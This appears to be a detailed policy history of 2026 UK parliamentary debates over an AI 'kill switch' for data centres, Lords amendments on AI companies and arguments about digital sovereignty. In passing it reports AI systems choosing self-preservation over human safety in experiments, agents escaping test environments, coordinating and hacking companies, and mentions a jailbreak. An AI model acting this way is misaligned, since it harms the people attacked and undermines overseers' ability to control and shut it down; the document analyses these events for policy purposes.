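The Commons considered new clause 12 in a single debate with 18 other new clauses and 28 amendments during the Bill's remaining stages on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2026). Several MPs used the phrase "kill switch" to describe how they feared Chinese manufacturers could remotely disable buses, cars and industrial machines containing their communications parts. They wanted to keep such switches out of Britain. Matt Western, who chaired the joint committee on national security strategy, said that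 Norway and Denmark had discovered them in hundreds of imported buses.

Nobody applied that worry to Sobel's proposal, though it was relevant. Equipment that can shut down a data centre on a minister's order is an attractive target for a hostile state, which might forge the order or take over the equipment. The requirement for secure communication channels partly addressed this risk. The risk would also have depended heavily on whether the equipment acted automatically or an engineer on site had to check the order first, which the clause left to the regulations.

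Sobel began by saying that the advantage of having data centres in Britain was that the government could regulate them. He said shutting one down was a grave decision that should belong to the Secretary of State, as somebody who would put national security and the public interest first. He cited Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking abilities, as a sign of how quickly the danger was growing.

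He cited the Civil Contingencies Act as a precedent because it showed that Parliament had been willing to give ministers sweeping powers for extreme cases. This left him open to the reply that ministers already had the power he wanted. His stronger point would have been that the Act does nothing to prepare data centres for a shutdown order, though his speech did stress the equipment and the exercises.

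Sobel expected a small initial investment at "a handful of data centres", some of which already had what they needed. He compared this with the Synnovis attack, which had direct costs of at least £32.7 million. The comparison has some force, but he gave no estimate of what the equipment would cost. A handful is also hard to reconcile with the clause, whose duties extended to any data centre used to train, deploy or operate AI. The clause defined an AI system so broadly that this would have included nearly every commercial site in the country unless the regulations narrowed it. Using the switch could also cost far more than installing it, because other customers might lose their services too. That loss might be justified in a real catastrophe, but it would be harder to justify in a false alarm, which Sobel did not account for.

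Melanie Ward, the Labour MP for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy, gave the longest speech in support. She argued that AI companies were racing towards superintelligence faster than governments could regulate them, and that Britain had no means of switching off a system that escaped human control. She pointed out that the Trump administration, which was not known for regulating technology companies, had just used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from people outside the United States. If that government saw a need to act, she argued, Britain could not assume that it would never have to. The example supports having some power to intervene, but it gives less support to a switch in British data centres, because Washington acted on the company that controlled the models.

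The government had announced a social media ban for under-16s that week, and Ward thought the difficulty of enforcing it showed what happens when politicians regulate a technology ten years late. She asked ministers how they would obtain the powers in new clause 12 if they did not accept the clause.

Luke Myer, another Labour MP, backed last-resort powers more briefly. In 2020 a cyber-attack on Redcar and Cleveland council left about 135,000 residents without online services and cost more than £10 million. Some constituents doubted that Russia would bother with a small council, and Myer used the attack to show them that weak defences made it an easy target. The attack was a good argument for the Bill, but it had little to do with AI and would hardly count as "catastrophic", even on a generous reading.

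The Conservative and Liberal Democrat spokespeople did not mention new clause 12 in their speeches. The Liberal Democrats focused on new clause 13, which called for a strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Without either party's support, Sobel would almost certainly have lost a vote. He told the House that he would not ask for one and hoped the minister would consider adding the clause to the Bill. This avoided a heavy defeat shortly before the Bill went to the Lords. It also meant that no Labour MP had to decide whether to defy the whips to support the kill switch, so there is no count of how many would have done so.

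### The minister's reply

Narayan, the minister in charge of the Bill in the Commons, replied near the end of the debate. He said he recognised the concerns behind Sobel's amendment and pointed to the power to give directions in Part 4 of the Bill. A direction could, for instance, require an organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model". He called these powers a backstop and encouraged Sobel and Ward to work with the government on other ways to reduce the danger.

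The measure in his example was much more limited than a kill switch. An electricity company that stops using a model is safer if the model is faulty or an attacker has taken control of it, but this would not stop an agent attacking the company from somebody else's servers.

Narayan could have given a better answer from the text of the Bill. As he had in committee, he spoke as if a direction could go only to an organisation whose own systems were compromised or under threat. Clause 43, as the government introduced it, refers to a compromise of "a relevant network and information system" and does not require the system to belong to the organisation that receives the direction. On that wording, the break-in at the electricity company could justify a direction to the data centre where the agent was running. The same applies to the attack on a hospital trust from servers in Slough, although Narayan's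 account had put that case in doubt. A court would start with the words of the Act and would turn to a minister's explanation only if those words were unclear.

Clause 43 also covers the threat of a compromise, so a minister might use it against a dangerous model still in training by directing the data centre's operator to disable the servers. The minister would have to consider that the threat created a risk to national security and that the order was necessary and proportionate. New clause 12 could seldom have been used before a model's release, so the government's own power was stronger on paper against the danger that mattered most to ControlAI.

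The government's power was weaker than new clause 12 on preparation and speed. Part 4 puts no general duty on data centres to install shutdown equipment or practise using it. The minister must normally consult the organisation before giving a direction, unless that is impracticable or would harm national security, and must allow a reasonable period to comply. If the organisation refuses, Part 4 gives officials no express power to go in and turn the machines off. Directions can also remain secret, whereas new clause 12 would have required a report to Parliament within seven days every time. Ward had asked how the government would obtain the powers in the amendment, and Narayan did not answer her on these points.

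Narayan argued in June that the Bill already gave ministers enough power to act. He did not make the Cabinet Office's later argument, in September, that Britain could not simply turn AI off. Sobel interrupted to say that the connections between data centres, AI development and the wider network were complicated, and asked Narayan to meet him and Ward. Narayan immediately took a question from another MP and answered only that one. The Commons passed the Bill later that day without new clause 12.

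## July to early September 2026: the proposal in the House of Lords

The Bill went to the House of Lords on 17 June 2026, the day after the Commons passed it without Sobel's clause. According to Westminster Brief, the minister who opened the second reading debate on 14 July mentioned AI only once, among the technologies that had helped people to work faster. The minister also called the directions in Part 4 "essential last-resort levers", a phrase close to Sobel's name for his shutdown power. The minister's examples were much milder than a shutdown. A minister might tell a whole sector to follow new guidance in a crisis, or make an organisation remove an intruder from its network.

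The Earl of Effingham, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that AI did not appear to feature in the Bill and asked how the government would respond to cyber-attacks that used AI. He supported the Bill's aims and did not ask for a power to shut anything down. But he pointed out that Parliament was unlikely to pass a law on cyber security every year, so this one had to last. With no AI bill in sight, peers who wanted rules for AI had the same reason as Sobel to use this Bill.

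Effingham's complaint was only partly fair. The Bill's duties to protect networks, such as a hospital's, covered attacks by AI agents as well as human hackers, though they mentioned neither. The Bill did much less about the companies that build and run AI. Over the summer a few peers tabled amendments covering these companies, among many amendments on other subjects.

### Clement-Jones's argument in January

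Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired a Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018, had raised that problem in a debate on 8 January. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records him saying that voluntary approaches were failing. He wanted binding legislation in place before anyone built superintelligence, "with clear mandates, not advisory powers".

He had two kinds of evidence that people might lose control of AI. One was a spying campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025, in which the attackers used AI agents to break into organisations. The other was the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's report of experiments in which AI systems chose their own preservation over human safety. Neither was quite proof, because people had directed the spying and researchers usually design such experiments to provoke the behaviour. The experiments are therefore little guide to how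 often it would happen in ordinary use.

Clement-Jones proposed basing the law on international standards for matters such as testing and monitoring, and did not yet ask for a kill switch. Lord Leong replied for the government that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", by the bodies that already oversee each sector. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this left the developers of general AI unregulated. Leong answered that AI had several layers, including the infrastructure, the data and the model, and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate.

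There is a good reason to regulate AI where people use it. A health regulator knows which mistakes are dangerous in a hospital, and the same model may be harmless in an estate agent's office. But a fault in a model affects all its users at once, and a health regulator cannot make the developer fix it.

### Agents that left their test environments

During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta admitted that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. This was better evidence than Clement-Jones had in January.

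The best-known case was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Mondaq reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were in contact with one another for several days before anyone noticed. About 700 of them then carried out the attack. Anthropic later checked its own agents and found similar incidents.

The incidents made it hard for ministers to dismiss rogue AI as science fiction, but they were weaker evidence for a kill switch. Neither ITPro nor Mondaq mentions a company that refused to stop its agents, and none of the incidents they describe came close to the "catastrophic risk" in Sobel's clause. The more obvious problem at Hugging Face was the delay in noticing the attack. A minister cannot order the shutdown of an agent that nobody knows about, so the attack was stronger evidence for monitoring and compulsory reports.

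### Amendment 84

Clement-Jones tabled his shutdown amendment over the summer, probably by 14 August. An earlier list of amendments had nothing at the same place in the Bill. UK Parliament's list of 21 August showed the amendment, signed by him and Baroness Kidron, and did not mark it as new since the previous list, dated 14 August. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative who was chief executive of the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015, had signed it by 26 August. Judging by the numbers on either side, it was amendment 84.

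The signatories were a Liberal Democrat, an independent and a Conservative. Nobody from Labour signed, although Labour MPs had led the campaign in the Commons. Most of the wording came from a clause Sobel had written before the Hugging Face attack, so the summer's incidents gave peers a new argument for an existing proposal.

Clement-Jones kept Sobel's three-part emergency test but changed the second part, which required AI to have caused or contributed to the compromise of a computer system. In UK Parliament's list of 26 August, the AI system could be one "operating from data centres or deployed on a substantial scale". A system running in a data centre therefore counted no matter how few people used it.

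This fixed a fault in Sobel's version, which might not have covered a criminal's private copy of an open-weight model. The Lords version would have covered such a copy if, for example, it attacked an electricity company from rented servers in Slough.

The fix was incomplete because Clement-Jones did not make the same change to the list of things a minister could shut down, which covered data centres and AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale". Read literally, the list would have let the minister close the whole data centre in Slough but not order the operator to stop the one private agent running there. A court might well decide that a power to close a data centre includes a power to close part of it, but an operator whose other customers included hospitals would want to be sure of that before receiving an order.

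The new wording also covered one of ControlAI's main fears, a model that escapes control during training and takes over the data centre's systems. Such a model would have been operating from a data centre, so it no longer mattered that the developer hadn't released it. The power still didn't cover a model that had only looked dangerous in tests.

The Lords version was stronger for models that run abroad. It covered any AI system available to a substantial number of people in Britain, and it placed duties on "AI providers", the companies that deploy such systems. A minister could therefore have addressed an order to an American developer as well as to the owner of a building. However, regulations under clause 29 can bind only organisations that carry on an essential activity in the United Kingdom or are critical suppliers to one. Clement-Jones's text required ministers to impose duties on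 AI providers but did not specify whether that limit still applied. A court would probably have tried to give the requirement some effect, but enforcing an order against a company with no staff or property in Britain would have been harder.

Peers mostly copied Sobel's text on safeguards, including its gaps. Neither House could have voted to end a shutdown, and a company that obeyed an order at once would still have had no special right of appeal.

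The text also contained a new mistake. Officials were supposed to give written notice, and tell the operator about the High Court, when they used the powers in subsection (7) to close premises or turn off systems. But the text attached this duty to subsection (6), which set the prison sentences. Somebody had apparently inserted the sentences and forgotten to renumber the references that followed. Judges can correct such an obvious slip, and government lawyers would have caught it if ministers had taken up the idea.

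Sobel's version created an offence but set no punishment for it. The Lords version allowed up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. The prison term would rarely have applied, because data centre operators and AI providers are nearly always companies, which cannot go to prison, and the text did not extend the offence to their directors. Another amendment, from Baroness Morgan of Cotes, Kidron and Baroness Ludford, would have let regulators fine senior executives, but only for breaches of the NIS Regulations.

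The most serious gap in enforcement remained, since the text still did not expressly make it an offence to disobey a shutdown order.

### The amendments on AI companies

Several other amendments would have put AI companies under the Bill's ordinary rules, so that regulators could deal with them before an emergency. The simplest was Kidron's proposal to add "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service, which already included search engines. On 21 August Kidron's explanation referred to language models and chatbots. By 26 August it also mentioned AI agents, and Clement-Jones had signed the amendment.

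Under this change, AI companies would have had to manage the risks to their computer systems and report significant incidents. The Bill exempts small digital companies, so Kidron also proposed a power to apply these duties to a small company that posed an unusually large risk. Either the Information Commission, which supervises digital services, or the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, could have used this power.

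Harding also wanted regulated organisations to report near misses and cyber threats within 72 hours. If peers had combined this with Kidron's definition, a developer whose agent left a test environment would arguably have had to tell a regulator, even if the agent did no lasting damage. These amendments suited the summer's incidents better than the kill switch did.

A more ambitious amendment from Kidron, Clement-Jones and Harding set "red lines" for AI products, following an international campaign that Clement-Jones had joined. A company would have had to show that its product could not, for example, evade shutdown or carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. AISI would have had to assess and approve the product before anyone in Britain could use it.

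The red line on shutdown was a sensible companion to amendment 84, because an order to turn off a system is of little use if the system can evade it. But the scheme would have been very hard to run, because tests can rarely prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability. AISI had tested just over 30 frontier models by January, according to Leong, and the scheme was not limited to frontier models and did not define an "AI product". It might also have kept the most capable models out of Britain, including Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities would have left it little chance of approval.

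Clement-Jones added a narrower alternative shortly before the debate. AISI would have set safety standards for certain frontier models, inspected those models and required a company to suspend any that failed. It could have used these powers where a model's capabilities posed a material risk to the systems behind essential services. It would not have had to wait for a compromise, so in this respect the amendment went further than the kill switch. AISI could have kept a dangerous model off the market based on an inspection, although the power to suspend covered the model's "provision or deployment" and did not clearly extend to training. Ministers would have had to create procedures for notice and appeal, which amendment 84 largely lacked.

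Lord Tarassenko concentrated on the companies that use AI. One of his three amendments would have required digital services that relied on an AI product to follow AISI's guidance as well as the Information Commission's. According to Mondaq, the Hugging Face attack was a reason for all three amendments.

### The debate in Grand Committee

The Grand Committee sat on 1 and 3 September and probably discussed the kill switch on the first day. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the call in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* on the morning of Thursday 3 September, and Thursday sittings normally begin after lunch. Amendment 84 could still have come up on the first day despite its high number, because peers debate amendments in groups by subject, and Kidron's on AI products came near the top of the list.

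Clement-Jones argued that the security services and regulators had no statutory power they could use quickly to compel a shutdown. He called the proposed power a "vital safety net" that would stop a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure", in remarks ITPro quoted from the BBC.

He was right about the security services and regulators, since the existing emergency powers belong to ministers. But amendment 84 would also have given the power to a minister. It let the Secretary of State choose somebody else to enforce the duties, but not to decide on a shutdown. His separate amendment on AISI came closer to providing what he said was missing. The kill switch would not have been agile at first either, because ministers would have had to make the regulations before anybody could use it. Once the regulations existed and the data centres had practised, using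 it would have been quicker than working out during an attack whether the Civil Contingencies Act applied.

The other obvious reply to Clement-Jones was Part 4 of the Bill, which Narayan had offered to Sobel in June as a backstop. But the government was about to make Part 4 weaker against an attacking agent. Clause 43, as the Commons passed it, did not say whose system had to be compromised before a minister could give a direction. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister handling the Bill in the Lords, had tabled an amendment that would require the compromised system to be one that the organisation receiving the direction used or relied on for its own essential work, or one associated with it.

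This change, which UK Parliament's list of 4 September calls "a drafting amendment", would bring the clause into line with Narayan's description. Its effect would go beyond drafting, because it would also remove the best argument for using Part 4 against an agent in a data centre. If an agent in a Slough data centre broke into a hospital's network, the minister could still direct the hospital. To direct the data centre, the minister would have to show a threat to the data centre's own systems, or argue that the hospital's network was associated with them.

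Lloyd's amendments also contained a new power for ministers to order an organisation to stop using a named supplier's goods or services if their use created a risk to national security, even if the supplier was abroad. If an American model were dangerous, a minister could order hospital trusts to stop using it without needing the American company to cooperate. Ministers would first have to make regulations listing the kinds of organisation they could direct, though in an urgent case Parliament could approve these afterwards. The power would protect organisations that depended on a faulty or hostile model, but it would not stop an agent from attacking them from somebody else's servers.

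Lloyd refused the amendments that would have brought AI companies under the Bill. One of her reasons was that the Bill regulated critical organisations whatever technology they used. Leong had given a similar answer in January. This describes the Bill's treatment of hospitals and power companies well, but it is a less convincing reason to leave out AI companies. The Bill also regulates cloud companies, data centres and managed service providers, largely because so many other organisations depend on them. If hospitals came to depend on one company's model in the same way, that company would be critical too. Lloyd could have answered that a regulator might designate it as a critical supplier, but the regulator would have to do this one company at a time.

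She also argued that regulating developers would not stop hostile misuse. Such misuse is a serious danger, and Mondaq mentions an open letter in which 100 companies, including Google and OpenAI, warned that attacks run by AI would become more widespread within months. Her argument is largely true for open-weight models, since a criminal with a private copy can ignore the rules that bind the developer. But a developer that keeps its weights secret can watch for misuse and close accounts. Anthropic's detection of the spying campaign that Clement-Jones cited in January shows that such monitoring can work.

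Her argument also did not address the summer's incidents, in which agents had escaped from tests without any hostile outsider misusing them. In those cases, the developer was the obvious organisation to regulate. By October the government had moved some way towards this view. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government tabled a clause that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world.

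Amendment 84 did not get into the Bill. A Grand Committee cannot vote, and the list for its next sitting began at clause 37, so by the end of 3 September Clement-Jones had either withdrawn the amendment or not moved it. He and Kidron could still propose it again at report stage, where peers can defeat the government. Kidron had defeated the government in March on another bill, with an amendment making it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism. Lord Hanson, the minister in that debate, had objected that the offence would not apply to overseas companies. Peers backed the amendment by 203 votes to 148, de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*.

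Kidron had complained in March that the government's alternative "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". Ministers could have made the same criticism of amendment 84, which would have allowed but not required them to create a kill switch.

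## June to September 2026: the argument that Britain must first depend less on foreign technology

In early September, Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that the Lords' proposal for emergency powers over AI systems and data centres was "a necessary safeguard" that "only solves half the problem". He argued that Britain ran so much of its infrastructure, defence and business on foreign services that foreign governments and technology companies already had a kill switch over the country. He wanted ministers to pair the new power with a procurement policy that put British-built technology first.

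Civo would obviously benefit from that policy. Boost co-founded the company in 2018, and it competes with Amazon and Microsoft partly by advertising its digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the hardware, software and services it depends on. Boost's post, *The AI kill switch problem nobody wants to talk about*, ends by offering readers Civo's white paper on the subject. Boost's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere. The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins told the Commons in June that 83% of British IT decision-makers worried about how geopolitics might affect their control of data, a figure from a Civo study. ITPro cites a survey in which 74% of businesses feared losing access to cloud services, but Proton, which ran it, sells alternatives to American online services. Both surveys measured worry, which is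 poor evidence of how likely a cut-off is.

Set out in steps, the argument has three premises:

1. British organisations, including those that run essential services, depend on a few foreign companies for cloud computing and AI.
2. Those companies, or the governments that can give them orders, might withdraw the services.
3. Buying British technology would remove much of that danger.

Boost concluded that a shutdown power was not enough by itself. He called ending Britain's dependence on foreign technology the best way to remove the gravest risks, but he did not ask ministers to delay the power until Britain was less dependent.

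### How far Britain depends on foreign companies

Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, said in Parliament on 16 June that Amazon and Microsoft together had 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, according to Westminster Brief's record. The public cloud is computing that companies rent out to customers over the internet. She cited the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Ofcom had published the same range for 2022 when it referred the market to the CMA. The CMA's own investigation, which ended in July 2025, put each company at 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, or 60% to 80% together. Her figure is therefore about right, though perhaps a little high.

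The government's own dependence is harder to measure. Onwurah had asked ministers about it for seven years and found that nobody tracked it across departments. Collins gave a partial measure, saying that about 55% of central government organisations reported having more than 60% of their systems on the cloud. Two American companies hosted the great majority of those cloud systems. Crown Hosting, a domestic service, held only 4% of the government's older systems.

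All these figures cover computers rather than models, and a customer of a British cloud company may still depend on a model in the United States. Nobody in the debate gave a market share for models, but Britain probably depends on foreign suppliers even more for models than for computers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) said in July that a few companies in the United States and China did most of the advanced development, and that Britain's future terms of access were unclear. The first premise is true of both cloud computing and AI.

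### The American order of June 2026

The second premise may have seemed more plausible than it had in May after the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the week before the Commons debate. Melanie Ward cited these controls to MPs. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, reports that American officials had discovered a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Their ban covered all foreign nationals, even those working for American AI companies, and Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks. The European Commission responded that security was a shared concern and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

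Washington issued the order because it was worried about a security flaw, not because of any quarrel with Britain, and British customers lost the models along with everyone else abroad. This makes the episode better evidence for Boost than a deliberate attack on an ally would have been, since an ally may quite often act on its own security worries. Onwurah cited it in the debate to pre-empt any claim by a minister that foreign interference with Britain's digital plans was highly unlikely. By August the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

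A company can also cut off a customer without a government's order. Graeme Downie, a Labour MP worried about Chinese components, reminded the House that Russian forces stole more than two dozen John Deere tractors in Ukraine in 2022. According to Hansard, the American manufacturer locked the machines remotely and made them useless. A manufacturer with that ability could also lock a paying customer's machines.

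The June order is weaker evidence about cloud computing. It covered two models, and most of their users could have gone back to an older model or tried a competitor's. If the US government told Amazon to drop its British customers, hospitals and tax offices might lose systems they could not replace, and Amazon would lose a large market, so the government would have far stronger reasons not to give such an order. The second premise is therefore well supported for new models but more speculative for the cloud services that the 70% to 80% figure describes.

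### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the AI Security Institute

A second dispute over access began in September and involved the government itself. AISI normally tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Narayan, by then AI minister, told Sandle of Reuters over the summer that this testing covered almost every frontier model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which followed up the Financial Times's report.

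It is unclear why AISI did not get early access to Anthropic's model. According to Minval Politika's summary, only vetted American organisations received it at first, so AISI was not singled out. Some British officials suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but the Financial Times could not confirm this. Anthropic declined to comment, though it had promised to work with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

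On 25 September Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was not expected to give AISI its new models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Bloomberg report that the White House had told both companies to withhold the models until American authorities judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later gave this request as the reason AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. That fits the officials' suspicion, but Anthropic had never explained its decision to the institute.

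Washington reversed its policy in October after lobbying by Narayan, who announced on the 12th that AISI would again test the most powerful models before release. Narayan was "very confident" about the latest generation, but the Bloomberg story does not record whether AISI had by then received Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the agreement would last, Narayan replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology had "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", which is close to Boost's argument. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model. The government had promised the institute another £120 million in October, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports, but the money does not allow AISI to compel Anthropic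 to share its models.

The episode supports Boost's premise that access depends on decisions made abroad, but it gives little support to his remedy. When AISI missed Mythos 5.1, the government lost information about what a dangerous model could do, but no British hospital lost a service. The government would have lost the same information even if every hospital in the country had rented its servers from Civo.

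### New clause 13

MPs had already voted on a version of the remedy. On 16 June, in the same debate as Sobel's shutdown amendment, Collins proposed new clause 13, which would have made the government publish a Digital Sovereignty Strategy within 12 months of the Bill becoming law. The strategy would have covered the risks of foreign interference and of reliance on foreign hardware, software and suppliers. It would also have committed the government to prioritising technology developed in Britain by British organisations in the computer systems of every organisation regulated under the Bill, many of them private companies.

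Twenty MPs backed the clause, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT*. *MPs urged to vote for a Digital Sovereignty strategy*, from the British digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, lists Labour's Clive Lewis and the Greens' Siân Berry and Adrian Ramsay among them. Collins argued that the Bill's other protections would mean little if Britain did not control the underlying infrastructure. British technology firms had told her that other European governments bought their services but the British government did not.

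Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, said it was impossible to be fully sovereign in a global market. He argued that Britain should instead make itself indispensable to other countries' supply chains, through strengths such as chip design and quantum technology, so that it had leverage over them. Collins objected that the clause asked only for a strategy, in which ministers could decide what needed to be British. Spencer pointed to the commitment to prioritise British technology and said that moving away from foreign products would be a burden on companies.

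Each was partly right about the clause. It did contain a preference for British products, so Collins was wrong to describe it as only a request for a plan. But a preference is much weaker than a ban, and ministers would have chosen how strongly to apply it. Events that week had also exposed a weakness in Spencer's alternative. Leverage may deter a government from cutting Britain off to gain an advantage, but it is less likely to deter one that has found a jailbreak and wants a model withdrawn by the evening.

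The House rejected the clause by 255 votes to 77, according to UK Parliament's *Find House of Commons votes*. Spencer had said his party would not back it, but most Conservatives probably abstained rather than voting against it. In the next vote, on a clause the Conservatives had proposed, 258 MPs voted against, so nearly all the votes against both clauses must have come from the government's side.

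Narayan never told the House why the government opposed new clause 13, and the minister's closing speech omitted it while addressing many of the other proposals by number. The closest Narayan came to giving a reason was in response to new clause 3, a Liberal Democrat proposal for a published review of regulated organisations owned or controlled by foreign states. Narayan said the review would give useful insight to Britain's adversaries, take too much work and distract the government from better measures. The concern about adversaries might also apply to a strategy that listed Britain's weakest dependencies, although ministers could have kept the details secret. On foreign-made communications parts, Narayan preferred to look at dependencies across whole systems and cited existing laws on foreign investment and public procurement. Those laws can keep out a risky supplier but do not provide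 a replacement if a trusted one withdraws.

By October, Narayan's position sounded closer to Collins's. LBC reported that the minister would use the speech on the 12th to argue that Britain needed to develop more of its own technology.

### Objections to buying British

The third premise, that buying British would remove much of the danger, is the weakest. During Collins's speech another MP asked what could be done about the Taiwanese chips throughout the British technology market. Collins replied that this was why the country needed a strategy, which barely answered the question. British cloud companies fill their data centres with chips bought abroad, and no procurement rule could change that quickly.

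The objection is weaker than it looks because Britain would feel the loss of foreign chips much more slowly than the loss of foreign models. If Taiwan stopped selling chips tomorrow, those already in Slough would keep working for years, and Britain would have time to look for replacements, whereas a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers in minutes. A policy that dealt only with the withdrawal of models would still be worth having.

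The models themselves are a bigger difficulty. A hospital that moves from Amazon to Civo but keeps using an American model can still lose the model. To avoid that, it needs a model it can run on computers it controls, which in practice usually means an open-weight one. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A model half a year behind the best would usually be good enough for booking appointments or summarising patients' notes. But both models are Chinese. Having its own copy would protect the hospital from a sudden withdrawal, though the hospital would still rely on a foreign developer for improvements and might worry about what the developer had put into the model.

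Neither Collins nor Boost estimated how much more the British option would cost. Collins cited the National Audit Office's finding that price often decides what government buys, and she thought price should matter less. Boost's post compares AI to electricity, where no sensible business relies on a single power feed. The comparison is a good one, but a second feed costs money every year, even when the first one works. A hospital with a spare model would have to pay for the computers, test the model on its own records and train staff to use it.

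Boost's post is more cautious than his comments to ITPro. In the post, sovereignty means having options. Organisations would keep using the global cloud companies where that made sense, run some work on British or private systems, and build their software so that they could switch models without rebuilding it. This approach would have helped a business that lost Fable 5 in June, and it does not require every supplier to be British. A rule that put British products first might even undermine it, because if half the NHS moved to one British cloud company, a fire or bankruptcy there could do as much harm as an order from the US government.

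The last objection is that British ownership would do little for safety. A British company's data centre can run a dangerous model just as well as Amazon's can. If an AI agent on rented servers broke into a hospital's network, the nationality of the servers' owner would make no difference to the patients. British ownership might make the agent slightly easier to stop, because the owner would have no foreign parent company to consult and no foreign government telling it to disobey. But an American company's data centre in Slough is also subject to British law, so most of that benefit comes from the data centre being in Britain.

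### Being unable to stop a system, and being cut off from one

Much of the confusion came from people using "sovereign" to mean both having access to technology and having control over it. New clause 16, another proposal in the June debate, which never came to a vote, defined digital sovereignty partly as "secure, resilient, and reliable access to and control over" technology. A country without access can be cut off from a system it needs, while one without control may be unable to stop a system that is hurting it. Boost was talking mainly about access, while supporters of the shutdown power were talking about control. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI said that Britain was not sovereign if it could not pull the plug, and Ward told the Commons that kill switches would give Britain "sovereign control" over the worst dangers of AI.

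The remedies differ too. Suppose a hospital uses an American model to sort urgent referrals, and the US government orders the developer to stop serving foreigners. The hospital would need a second model or enough staff to do the work by hand, and a British kill switch would provide neither. If instead an AI agent in a British data centre were locking the hospital's doctors out of their records, an order to the data centre could end the attack, but a second model for referrals would not.

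Reducing dependence on foreign technology would not let Britain stop every AI system. The leading American developers are subject to US law, yet members of Congress still thought the country needed an AI Kill Switch Act. DW observed that even with that law, the government would rely on private companies to cooperate. Britain would face the same problem if it had its own frontier developers, though those companies would be under its jurisdiction, unlike companies running models abroad.

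Reducing dependence on foreign technology can make dangerous AI harder to shut down. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model need not fear that the developer will withdraw it, but neither need a criminal. If Britain encouraged more organisations to run private copies as insurance, a minister might have to search more places for a dangerous one. With a closed model, the minister would have only one company to order to shut it down, but most closed models are run by companies that answer first to the US government.

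Still, Boost was right to link a kill switch to reducing dependence on foreign technology, though for a reason he did not give. A minister who shuts down a widely used model, or a large data centre, also cuts off everyone who depends on it. If hospitals have no substitute, the minister will hesitate, perhaps for hours while the attack spreads. If they can switch to another system, the order does much less harm and the minister can give it sooner. This is a good reason to build up alternatives alongside a kill switch, but it does not justify waiting for them, because equipping and rehearsing a shutdown at a site in Slough would take much less time than changing where the country buys its technology.

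## The week of the refusal, 8 to 11 September 2026

A month before the refusal, ministers were still saying they might regulate AI. Burnham had recently become Prime Minister and had given Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table. On 3 August CNA's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation* carried a Reuters interview in which Narayan said that if regulation came to seem useful for protecting the public, "of course, we will look at it". Four days earlier, Anthropic had announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during security tests. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the models were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, so they had probably not set out to escape.

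Narayan had offered to consider a law only if AISI's voluntary testing agreements with the companies no longer protected the public. A law requiring companies to submit their models for testing would not have given ministers the power to shut anything down, so the refusal in September did not break his promise. But his condition came closer to being met on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI.

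Committees of MPs were already asking whether voluntary testing was enough. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face attack. She asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements, and requested an answer by 18 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

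### Tuesday 8 September: a bill to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel's next proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, went much further than a kill switch. It would have banned the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drafted the bill and published the text on 7 September. Sobel introduced it the next day under the ten minute rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes in the main Commons chamber to argue for a new bill. Such bills almost never become law without government support. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists the motion between a ministerial statement on online safety and the day's main business, the Health Bill.

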